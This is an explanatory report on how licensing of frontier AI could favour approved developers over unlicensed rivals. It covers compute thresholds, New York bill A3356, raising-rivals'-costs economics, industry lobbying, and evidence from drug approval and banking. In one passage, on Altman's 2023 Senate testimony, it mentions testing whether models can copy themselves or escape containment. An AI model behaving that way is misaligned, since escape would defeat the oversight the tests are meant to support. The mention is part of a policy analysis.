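# How AI licensing can favour approved developers over unlicensed rivals

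## What an AI licence is and where it can apply

An AI licence is official permission that a developer must hold before it may train, release or operate an AI model. Governments have long required airlines, drug makers, power stations and banks to hold licences. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have proposed licences for the most capable AI models too. Supporters want someone to check dangerous models before the public can use them. Critics worry that licensing could shield large companies from competition, because those companies can probably get a licence, while start-ups, foreign firms and groups that publish their models for anyone to download may not be able to.

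Several arrangements resemble licensing, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens to a developer who goes ahead without permission. Under *licensing*, going ahead is itself unlawful, even if the model is harmless and the developer careful, and the authority can act without waiting for harm. Under *registration*, or filing, the developer notifies an authority, supplies information and carries on. A developer who doesn't file has broken only a filing rule. But if the authority can refuse a filing, registration works as licensing whatever its name, because a developer whose filing is refused is in the same position as one without a licence.

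*Certification* is milder. An outside body checks the developer against a standard, and a developer without a certificate breaks no law but may lose customers. Ordinary safety regulation also lets developers start without permission, and punishes only those who break the standard. The hardest case is *de facto licensing*, in which developers wait for a government's consent although no statute requires it. The release approvals that emerged in the United States in 2026 are an example. An *approved developer* is one that holds the relevant permission, registration or informal clearance. An *unlicensed developer* is one that lacks it, perhaps because an authority refused or because the developer could not or did not want to apply.

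A government licence for AI is different from a copyright licence, which usually comes with published software and sets out what the owner allows users to do with it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Responsible AI License, which restricts the uses of a model that anyone can download. A copyright licence is a private arrangement between owner and user, while the state grants a government licence to a developer. A model could have a very permissive copyright licence and still be illegal to release without a government licence.

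### Three stages, and two things to license

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developing one takes three stages, and Gregory Smith (2024) points out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a government could require permission at any of them. First, the developer needs a computing facility with thousands of specialised chips, which it may own or rent. It then trains the model, which starts as random numbers and acquires its abilities by processing enormous amounts of data. Finally, the developer releases the model to users.

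Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, illustrates this with Microsoft, which supplied the hardware on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre. OpenAI would then need one licence to train a model in an approved Microsoft centre and another to offer the finished model to customers. OpenAI could therefore meet all of its own requirements and still have nowhere to train if Microsoft failed to qualify.

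Other designs need fewer permits. A government could issue one licence before training starts, with conditions that last through release. It could instead license only the release, and refuse if the developer had trained the model carelessly. Under that design, a developer might spend its whole training budget before learning whether it could sell the model.

Smith argues for regulating training, rather than only checking the finished product as regulators do with medicines, because a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre long before release. Anderljung and colleagues add that the boundary between development and release is blurry, since developers use models internally and try them out on small groups first, and that some models may never go on general sale. They also cite precedents in American law, which requires a special certificate to test an experimental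 aircraft and makes most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens register, submit to inspections and undergo security assessments.

A government could also choose to license either the activity or the entity, as Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote, and the choice matters a good deal for competition. European banks are licensed as companies, and a supervisor can withdraw the licence, whereas a drug company needs approval for each drug. If AI regulators copied banking, a developer could release model after model once it had a licence, so the main barrier would be getting that licence. If they copied medicines, even the largest developer would need new approval for every release. A company with a dozen products on the market can survive a delay that would put a company with one out of business, so this approach may be less fair to newcomers than it sounds.

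### Compute thresholds and open weights

A licensing law also has to define which models it covers, usually with a compute threshold. *Compute* is processing power, and engineers measure the amount used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations, as a possible threshold. They estimated in 2023 that the computing alone would cost close to $100 million or more.

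A numerical threshold has practical advantages. A developer can tell from its training plan whether it will exceed the threshold, and officials need not guess what the model will be able to do. Anyone who can spend $100 million on chips can presumably also afford to comply, and academic and small developers would know that the rule does not apply to them.

But algorithms improve, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. The threshold could fall by formula to keep up, as Anderljung and colleagues suggest. A lower threshold would also cover developers with smaller budgets, however, so needing a licence would be a weaker sign that a developer can afford one.

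Developers could also combine their efforts. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another downloads it and trains it with a further 3 × 10^25. The model's total training compute is then 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold, though neither developer crossed it alone. Anderljung and colleagues tentatively suggest a light set of rules for publishing models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold.

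This gap exists because of *open-weight models*, whose developers release the weights for others to download. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up the finished model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and modify it. Meta released its Llama models this way. A company that keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet can change or withdraw the model quickly. A regulator could revoke an open-weight developer's licence, but no one could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

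### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation*, written by 24 people from universities, think tanks and AI companies, bases its case on three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and its developer may not notice them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people misusing it. And models spread quickly, through theft, leaks, publication or imitation. A fine after the event therefore looks inadequate, because once a model has helped someone build a biological weapon, the harm is done and the model may already be on thousands of computers. A licence moves the check earlier, when refusing permission can still prevent harm.

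Anderljung and colleagues treat licensing as a last resort, though. They first want governments to help write safety standards and to collect information about what developers are doing. Voluntary certification could encourage compliance, and a supervisory authority could punish developers who fall short. A licence is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", and then only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They did not think the models of 2023 met that test, and warned that licensing them might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. That judgement covers only that generation of models, so regulators would have to apply the test again to the models of 2026.

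The paper also accepts much of what critics say. A licensing regime could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. It could lead to *regulatory capture*, in which firms steer the regulator towards their own interests, because those firms have the expertise the regulator needs. Officials could also abuse the power to decide who may build AI. The paper suggests subsidies for smaller organisations, powers against abuse of market dominance, and waiting periods before people move between the regulator and the industry. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would expect to be among the first licence holders. These ties are a reason to read the argument closely, but they don't refute it, and the same authors wrote the warnings about incumbents.

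The US government acted first on the milder parts of the proposal. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of next-generation models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing itself in a bipartisan framework, which Congress has not enacted.

### A licence on paper: New York's A3356

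State legislators have gone further, at least in drafting bills. The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, New York State Assembly bill A3356, shows how such a licence could be written into law. Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced it in January 2025.

The bill has no compute threshold. Anyone who operates a "high-risk" system in the state would have to apply for a licence, and the list of high-risk uses includes health care, vehicles, critical infrastructure, credit scoring, targeted advertising and help with decisions at any government agency. A three-person start-up with a credit-scoring tool would therefore need a licence, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had in mind a much narrower class of models. For autonomous weapons, the duty to apply would begin at development. If the public can download a system's source code, the platform that hosts it would have to apply.

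A company would apply to New York's secretary of state, naming its officers and describing the system's known uses. The secretary could refuse on finding that the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not command the confidence of the community. This test is largely a judgement about people, and it gives the secretary wide discretion. The licence combines the company and model types, because a company would pass the fitness test for its first system and then need a supplemental licence, on the same terms, for each further one.

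The bill does not specify fee amounts. Fees would depend on the size of the business, the risk and the expense of enforcement, and together they would have to fund the whole scheme. Ongoing compliance is probably the larger burden. Each operator would need an ethics and risk management board of at least five people from outside its management, and the board would report every year on all possible uses of the system, however unlikely. The later sections, in LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025), would also require automatic logs that licensees must keep for ten years, and would make licensees pay for the secretary's examinations of their books and code.

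Developers would also have to wait for decisions. A licensee could make minor updates freely, but would need the secretary's consent to add a feature or change how the system makes decisions. The secretary would have 30 business days to answer and could extend that once, by up to another 30. If the secretary didn't answer in time, the change would be approved. For a full rewrite, the secretary could take 180 business days, which is more than eight months, and could extend that too. The bill sets no deadline for deciding a first application.

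The secretary could revoke a licence for missed reports, unpaid charges, any breach of the act, facts that would have justified refusing the licence, or knowingly letting an outside company's uncertified system connect to the licensee's own. In urgent cases, the secretary could suspend a licence for up to 30 days without a hearing. Operators who never applied would face an order to stop, and those who had wilfully failed to register could face punitive fines and a ban on future licences. Anyone, licensed or not, who wilfully let high-risk source code spread beyond control without written authorisation would commit a felony. The definition of "source code" leaves unclear whether it would cover a model's weights, a surprising gap given the bill's focus on containment.

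The bill has not become law. LegiList's *A 3356* shows it still in the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, with no action after 7 January 2026. LegiScan's *New York Legislature* reports that the legislature has since ended its session, so the bill has in all likelihood lapsed. An earlier version also got no further than committee in the 2023–2024 session, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195*.

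Most bills die in committee, so this is weak evidence about the merits. Still, the same legislators were willing to pass AI laws. They approved the RAISE Act, which deals with frontier models, in 2025, and a fairly wide range of other AI measures in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). Two of the bills that passed both houses would require notices on generative AI systems and annual reports from certain businesses, according to the National Law Review's *AI in the Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). A company can meet these disclosure requirements without anyone's consent.

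### How a licence can favour its holders

A licence can help approved developers through cost and delay, permission to release, compute, and money. Cost and delay are the most familiar of these. Requirements such as an outside board, a decade of logs and an eight-month wait are easier to bear for a company with a legal department and other products on sale than for one with a single model and a year's cash. Economists call it *raising rivals' costs* when a firm gains from a burden that falls harder on its competitors than on itself.

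Requiring a licence to release a model favours approved developers more directly, because unlicensed rivals may not sell their models, however good they are. Where officials decide case by case, the order of their decisions can also determine who reaches customers first.

Restrictions on compute matter because they apply before a model is built. If the owner of a licensed data centre may train models only for licensed developers, as in Smith's example, an unlicensed developer loses the means to build a model at all.

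Investors and customers may also avoid an unlicensed developer, since a regulator could shut it down. A3356 would have made it simple to check whether a developer was licensed, because the secretary would have published a directory of licensees and nobody else could have claimed to hold a licence.

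## How compliance costs and delay affect large and small developers

Economists have long suspected that licensed firms often wanted the licensing requirement. This suspicion comes mostly from George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments have a power to coerce that no company has, and an industry can try to benefit from that power by asking for cash, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices.

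Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer the government to limit its competitors rather than give it cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidies. He cited the American airline regulator, which had not approved any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In road haulage, the number of federally licensed carriers fell while freight grew enormously, even though hauliers were filing more than 5,000 licence applications a year.

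An AI licence would also control entry. Whether licensing helps established firms is a separate question from whether those firms brought it about, though Stigler's article tends to treat the two as one. The advantage depends largely on the arithmetic of compliance costs and delay, which is the same whoever asked for the licence.

### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Some of the expense of a licence is much the same for every applicant. Someone has to write the safety case, pay the outside assessors and answer the regulator's questions, whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Call this fixed cost F and the firm's yearly revenue R. The weight of the licence on the firm is then

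F / R

Suppose a licence costs $20 million. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $40 billion, but 50% for a firm with revenue of $40 million.

How realistic this example is depends on which developers the licence covers. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold costs roughly $100 million or more. A developer at that scale has already raised at least five times the price of the illustrative licence, probably from investors, so its revenue is a poor measure of what it can afford. The licence adds perhaps a fifth to its training bill. A broad licence like New York's A3356 would burden small developers more heavily, because the cost of an outside ethics board and ten years of logs doesn't shrink in proportion to company size.

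A firm that has not yet entered the market has to look ahead. Entry pays only if

expected profit > F + cost of delay

where the cost of delay is what the firm spends while it waits, plus any sales it loses. Suppose a start-up expects its model to earn $30 million over its life. After paying $20 million for the licence it would still have $10 million, so it would go ahead. Now add a six-month wait, during which it spends $2 million a month on salaries and idle chips. The total cost is $32 million and the start-up stays out. An established company has engineers to pay as well, but its existing products bring in the money to pay them.

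The chance of refusal also affects this calculation. If the model would earn $40 million but the authority approves only seven applications in ten, expected profit is $28 million, and the start-up again stays out. Uncertainty about the decision can therefore deter firms that the authority has never refused.

Stigler recognised that official procedure is expensive. He cited Robert Gerwig's finding that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because federal reviews added administrative costs, including those of delay. He counted such costs among the limits on what an industry gains from regulation, since its own members also pay them.

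### How an established firm can come out ahead

So far, the licence harms both firms, but it harms the large one less. The large firm might still oppose it to avoid paying the $20 million. Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* when a firm would be better off paying.

Salop and Scheffman imagined a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A new requirement raises the small firms' costs, so they sell less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. If a unit of service sells for $3 more and costs the dominant firm $1 more to supply, the firm makes an extra $2 on every unit, and may make more still by adjusting its output. Salop and Scheffman name product standards and government regulation among the ways to raise rivals' costs. The dominant firm doesn't have to drive anyone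 out of business or lose money first, as it would if it tried to ruin its rivals with low prices.

How far the price rises depends on the customers and the competitors. Salop and Scheffman's condition for the dominant firm to gain, slightly rearranged, is

increase in its average cost < increase in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d / ((1 − m) × s)]

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and m is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases, and s is the percentage by which the small firms expand their output. The right-hand side is the price rise. If m is 60%, d is 0.5 and s is 1, each extra dollar of rivals' cost raises the price by about 44 cents. If customers respond more strongly to price, with d at 2, the increase is only about 17 cents.

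How much an approved AI developer gains from licensing depends a good deal on how readily its customers would switch. If they can move to a model outside the licensing rule, perhaps to one that is free to download, the developer can't charge much more, and the licence may cost it more than it gains. A licensing rule with large gaps is therefore unlikely to enrich the firms it covers.

This model is difficult to apply to licences because a licence is mostly a fixed cost. It doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it gives a firm no direct reason to raise its price. It affects the market by changing how many firms can afford to operate in it. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, found that a firm can profit from an increase in everyone's fixed costs even if its own rise by as much as its rivals' or more, and even if it is less efficient than the firm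 it pushes out. Raising everyone's variable costs by the same amount is usually unprofitable.

When a competitor leaves the market, the remaining firms divide the customers among fewer sellers and compete less fiercely, so their total profits grow. In most standard models, each departure is worth more to the remaining firms than the one before. Hviid and Olczak prove that when profits behave this way, a firm that is sure to stay in the market gains by raising fixed costs just enough to remove one rival.

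The example below uses a made-up market and a textbook model in which identical firms decide how much to sell. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Firms in the market | Profit per firm before fixed costs | Profit with fixed costs of 20 | Profit with fixed costs of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | −4 | −9 |

With fixed costs of $20 million per firm, the market supports three firms, each making a profit of $5 million. A fourth would lose money. If a licence adds $5 million to each firm's fixed costs, three firms can no longer make a profit, so one leaves. The remaining two then make $19.4 million each, which is $14.4 million more than before, even after paying the extra $5 million. Customers have fewer suppliers to choose from and pay higher prices.

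This depends heavily on the firm being confident that another firm will leave. Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals who see a firm raise its own costs would correctly infer that it plans to stay, because a firm that planned to quit would have no reason to raise them. In AI, a developer with large reserves and several products can take this risk more safely than one that depends on its next funding round. The model also leaves out the rule's purpose. If a licence prevented a serious accident, customers and the public might be better off with two firms than with three.

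### When delay helps the followers

Delay strains small firms' finances more, but it also puts a leading developer's lead at risk, and leads have become short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top place changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

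A 30-day review, such as the one in the US executive order of June 2026, would use up about 61% of a developer's 49-day lead if its nearest rival didn't have to wait. The rival might be exempt, be in another country, or already have its model on the market. If both developers wait 30 days, they release their models in the same order and the same distance apart, but a month later.

The seven-week figure is based on models rather than companies, so Epoch AI recorded a change of leader when OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini. A company's lead can last longer than a model's, in which case a month's delay uses up a smaller share of it. The index also treats any difference in score as a lead, however small. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, a gap well within the margin of error.

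Most rivals outside an American review were also more than seven weeks behind. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that China has trailed the United States by an average of seven months since 2023. A 30-day delay would cut the open-weight gap by about a quarter and the Chinese gap by about a seventh. The competitors close enough to overtake the leader within a month would therefore mostly be other American companies, which would probably be under the same review. Rivals outside the review would gain ground but usually not catch up.

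A3356 allowed eight months or more for a full rewrite. At the average gaps Epoch AI found, an exempt open-weight rival or a Chinese one could match the waiting model during a delay that long, before the developer had permission to release it. Delay can therefore hurt the leading developer most, even though the fixed cost of compliance falls most heavily on small firms. This is probably why a large developer might welcome a licence in principle but fight hard over the deadline.

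### Regulatory capture and ordinary advantage

A firm can gain from a rule without any regulatory capture. In the licence example, the 0.05% and 50% figures would be the same even if the largest developers had opposed the licence and lost.

Experience also gives established developers an advantage, even if they do no lobbying and officials treat every applicant fairly. A developer's first application is likely to be its most expensive, because it has to find assessors, build tests and learn what officials want to see. If the first application costs $20 million and each later one costs $5 million, a company that has released four models has paid an average of $8.75 million per model, while a new competitor has paid $20 million for its only model.

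In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj describe how early success brings a developer further assets, including user data, influential benchmarks, and expertise in AI safety and governance. A safety team that a company built for its own reasons becomes an advantage when a regulator starts asking for safety reports.

Azoulay and colleagues also expect generative AI to become highly concentrated whether or not governments license it, because a few companies control the computing power and data that newcomers need. This makes it hard to measure how much licensing adds to concentration. If a country introduced licensing and had three large developers five years later, it might well have had three without it.

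The economist Sam Peltzman, who turned Stigler's theory into a formal model, later took a less absolute view of it. According to Conversable Economist (2022), Peltzman accepts that rules on drugs and banks may do good on balance while giving large firms an advantage over small ones. On this view, if a safety rule favours incumbents, legislators have to weigh that drawback against the rule's benefits.

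Political decisions don't always favour the largest firms. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence over a political decision than over a market, because politicians pay attention to the number of firms as well as their size. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input, and the largest only 3.8%. The same pressure is likely to produce exemptions for small AI developers.

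Regulatory capture and the ordinary advantage large developers have in meeting compliance costs need different remedies. Limits on lobbying, or on people moving between the regulator and the industry, may protect officials' independence, but they don't reduce a small company's $20 million compliance bill.

### Who asked for licensing, and who opposed it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave licensing its most prominent endorsement on 16 May 2023, when he asked a US Senate subcommittee for a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Under his proposal, a new agency would grant licences and could withdraw them from developers that failed to meet safety standards. Developers would first test whether their models could do dangerous things, such as copy themselves or escape the system that contains them, and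 independent auditors would check the process.

According to The Decoder, Altman also warned the senators against stifling start-ups and open-source developers with broad rules, which was his reason for a threshold. He said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, and GeekWire (2023) noted that he included his own. His stated case was much like the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which appeared later that year.

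Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, soon published a similar plan for a new agency to license "highly capable" models and leave the rest of the industry alone. Microsoft thought the dividing line should ultimately depend on what a model can do, but proposed using training compute until researchers had better measures of capability.

Other large companies disagreed. At the same hearing, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, said existing agencies could regulate AI. IBM later told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", because many firms contribute to a finished AI product and understanding of its risks keeps changing. Google also preferred to rely on the agencies that already regulate particular industries. Axios surveyed these positions in July 2023, when Meta had not declared a view on licensing and was preparing to offer its LLaMA model for commercial use.

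Open-source developers had the most reason to fear licensing. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes its models, told Axios that his company could disclose a model's performance and limits but couldn't know how everyone would use it. He was hesitant about a licence that would let a handful of firms continue the most advanced research while making it very hard for everyone else. He wanted the government to pay for better ways of measuring risk before it discussed licences.

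Senator Josh Hawley, who backed a licensing framework with Senator Richard Blumenthal, said a scheme that only large corporations could comply with would defeat its own purpose. Blumenthal agreed that smaller firms had to be able to comply. He believed this was possible but didn't explain how.

People with no AI model to sell also opposed licensing. The legal scholar Jiawei Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that licensing chatbots is unnecessary and could harm competition, because people can check a chatbot's answers against other chatbots and other sources. He is writing about misinformation, bias and offensive content, where a competing source can correct a bad answer. His argument applies much less to the dangers that Altman and Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, because a safer chatbot doesn't undo the help that another one gave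 to somebody building a weapon.

Two years after OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for licences, their leaders argued for as little regulation as possible at a May 2025 Senate hearing on competition with China. Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025) and stressed that badly considered rules must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, testified beside him. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes all four company witnesses as urging a hands-off approach.

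Some critics of licensing were not convinced by the change. In August 2025 *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest essay in AI Frontiers, stated that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for developer licensing. The essay gives no dates or details, and for OpenAI the claim fits 2023 far better than the testimony given three months before the essay. Its main complaint, which doesn't depend on who lobbied, is that closed developers can satisfy a licensing authority more easily because they keep control of their models, while developers who publish theirs can't show such control.

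### Does gaining from a rule show why a firm wanted it?

The fact that a rule would benefit a firm is weak evidence that the firm asked for it for that reason, as Stigler's own evidence shows. Altman's 2023 testimony in favour of licensing raised the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors, because it had the leading model and would probably have received one of the first licences.

Stigler compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s and found that they were looser where railway journeys were long. Trucks compete with railways mainly over short distances, so he concluded that the railways had obtained tight limits where trucks threatened them most. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation, that states with long railway journeys may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks are less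 dangerous on emptier roads. A government that cared only about safety might therefore have set the same limits. They add that Stigler assumed industry's interest conflicted with the public's without showing that it did.

Altman's conduct can also be read in two ways. His threshold would have exempted most start-ups, which suggests that he was not trying to crush them. But the few that might soon have trained a model above the threshold were the greatest threat to OpenAI, and they would have needed a licence. Exempting the rest would have exposed OpenAI to little competition.

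Zhang recounts that eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union because of overregulation. He may have wanted regulation only where he could shape it, but he could equally have supported a narrow licence for the most powerful models and thought the European proposals far too broad. That summer, Paul Barrett of New York University told Axios he worried that companies that welcome regulation in general find something wrong with each specific bill.

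OpenAI's reversal in 2025 doesn't settle whether it supported licensing in 2023 to keep out competitors. It had more competitors to keep out by 2025, so its opposition counts somewhat against the ladder theory. But its interests had also changed. When Altman first testified, GPT-4 held a lead that would last about a year. By 2025 leads lasted weeks, and a long approval process could have given developers in China the advantage. Altman gave competition with China as his reason, but he was also speaking to a Senate under different political control. He would probably have said much the same thing whether he was motivated by self-interest, a sincere change of mind or political tact.

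The split among the large companies is better evidence, because it counts against the idea that incumbents as a group wanted licensing. Google and IBM could have afforded any plausible licence, but both preferred existing agencies. That preference can also be explained commercially, since IBM sells AI systems to businesses in many industries, and a licence on one component might have held up the whole product. But when every position has a commercial explanation, those explanations can't be used to tell the sincere companies from the calculating ones.

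Stronger evidence of a company's motives would be its internal discussion of how licensing would affect its rivals, or its reaction to a design that kept the safety checks but removed its advantage. For example, if the state offered to pay smaller competitors' application costs, a developer that wanted licences for safety should have little objection, while one that wanted them as a barrier would have good reason to object.

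## What approval rules did to competition in medicines, banking and data protection

Researchers can measure how an approval rule affected competition without knowing why anyone wanted it. Some of the most useful studies cover medicines, banking and data protection. Medicines and banking require licences in the strict sense, because a company needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new drug or take insured deposits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets rules on personal data that companies must follow, but they do not need approval before launching an app or a website. The GDPR therefore shows how compliance costs can affect competition even without a licence requirement.

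### Medicines: why large firms wait less

In 1937 the American manufacturer S.E. Massengill shipped a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), which recounts the episode, proposes a similar approval system for frontier AI.

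Large drug companies have won FDA approval faster than small ones. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000. Within 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40% of the drugs from the firms with the largest sales, but only 15% of those from small firms. About one in four drugs from the small firms never won approval.

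Most earlier research covered only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. When Carpenter and colleagues added the unsuccessful ones, using a statistical method that can handle pending applications, the estimated effect of firm size grew by more than 250%. A firm with sales of $5.8 billion could expect approval about two months sooner than one with $2.1 billion. The expected gap between the smallest and largest firms was about two years.

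Regulatory capture would explain this pattern, but so would familiarity. If the FDA approves an unsafe drug, a quick recall won't repair the agency's reputation, so officials wait until they feel sure. They have a better idea of how carefully a firm works if it has already sent them 20 drugs. Carpenter and colleagues argue that familiarity can help even a firm whose safety record is slightly worse than average, so the advantage isn't simply a reward for good work.

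They tested the idea by counting each firm's previous submissions. A firm with about six more submissions than another waited about three months less. Once they allowed for these histories, and for mergers that combined two firms' histories, the advantage of size shrank by up to 55%. Pressure from patient groups and press coverage of particular diseases explained a further 15 to 20%.

The evidence for capture was weak. Foreign firms waited about two months less for approval than American ones, even though they cannot legally donate to American campaigns and so should have had less political influence. Older firms waited longer than younger ones. Lobbying spending mostly stopped predicting faster approval once Carpenter and colleagues accounted for previous submissions.

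However, their lobbying figures came from 1997 and 1998, so they had to assume that the same firms had been the big spenders in earlier decades. Their data also covered only drugs that reached the FDA, leaving out small firms that gave up during clinical trials, so the study may well understate the advantage of size. Familiarity also explains the later years less well, because after a 1992 law introduced fees to speed up reviews, the estimated benefit of each previous submission fell by half, while the advantage of size hardly changed.

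Being early to treat a disease may help too. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that the tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer for approval than the first. They point to AIDS, where political pressure on the FDA eased after it approved the first treatment, AZT, in 1987. The effect disappeared when they controlled for broad categories of disease, so it is less certain than the effect of familiarity. In a later article, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Zucker uses a formal model to show that either regulatory capture or consumer pressure could protect early applicants, even when later products are better.

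Easing entry rules can show how much they had restricted competition. Mulligan (2022) examined the easing, from 2017, of rules for makers of generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. More manufacturers entered and prices fell. He estimates that the extra competition discouraged some innovation, but that the benefits outweighed this loss. Other things also affect drug prices, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the easing caused the whole fall.

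Approval can also help a small company. A doctor who has never heard of the manufacturer can rely on the FDA's check, which may let a newcomer compete with a well-known company. Carpenter and colleagues measured how long firms waited for approval rather than how much they sold afterwards, so their results don't measure the value of that trust.

### Would small AI developers be easy to protect?

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that frequent applicants are likely to face shorter reviews, but calls the burden on small firms and new entrants a "shallow" challenge, meaning one with a ready solution. Its compute threshold would cover only the largest projects, so few small firms would need approval, and applicants' fees could subsidise those that did. It considers regulation's cost and delay for the whole American industry a much harder problem.

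How licensing affects small firms depends on the compute threshold. *Certified Safe* estimates that training a model with the capabilities associated with 10^26 FLOP cost over $150 million in 2024 and would cost only $1 million by 2028. Most of that saving comes from using less compute, so the cheaper model would fall below a fixed threshold. If the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, it would be licensing developers whose whole training budget was $1 million. Without a subsidy, they could not afford even a licence costing a fraction of the $20 million in the earlier example.

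*Certified Safe* also expects AI reviews to become faster as regulators and firms gain experience. It cites the FDA's median review time for new drugs, which fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But Carpenter and colleagues thought the growing number of FDA reviewers best explained the fall during the period they studied. An AI regulator that gained experience but no staff might not speed up nearly as much.

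### Banking: two explanations for the same missing banks

In the United States, a new bank needs a charter from a federal or state authority and deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. An average of more than 130 new banks opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015. The drop followed the financial crisis and the stricter rules introduced after it, and many people blamed the rules. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) asked how much of the drop would have happened without the stricter rules.

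There were good reasons to suspect that the economy discouraged new banks after the crisis. A new bank has no older loans that still earn higher rates, and it keeps much of its money in short-term reserves, so its income depends heavily on current interest rates, which were then close to zero. Established banks also expanded into far fewer new areas, even though some of the new rules didn't apply to them, such as one that required new banks to follow their business plans for seven years instead of three.

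Adams and Gramlich collected yearly data on almost every US county. They estimated how the number of new banks depended on interest rates, population, income, unemployment and residents' credit records, and added a variable for any other change from 2010 onwards. Their model predicted 136 new banks under 2006 conditions, and 34 under 2013 conditions with the post-2010 change left out. This suggests that low interest rates and weak demand would have caused about 75% of the decline even without new regulation. Most of their alternative models gave between 61% and 86%.

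When Adams and Gramlich kept the economy of 2006 and added only the post-2010 change, the predicted number of new banks fell from 136 to 9, a drop of 94%. This and the 75% drop from the weak economy add up to more than 100% because many would-be founders had more than one reason to stay out, so the study doesn't show that regulation caused the other 25%. For example, if the weak economy left 25 of 100 possible banks and the post-2010 change then stopped 94% of those, only one or two would open.

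The post-2010 change includes the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time as the regulation, such as greater fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the decline to 93% of it.

Low interest rates may have started the collapse in new bank formation, but they can't be the main reason it lasted. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5% in 2023, and still few new banks appeared. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) counts an average of fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024.

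Jones and colleagues attribute most of the decline in new banks to technology. A bank with a good app can serve a distant town without opening a branch, which leaves less room for a local newcomer. Using national figures from 1960 to 2023, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in spending on information technology (a fairly large but not extreme change) would cut the number of new banks by 88 a year, from 182 to 94. An equivalent rise in the capital that new banks need would cut it by 57, and an equivalent rise in the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, would cut it by 34.

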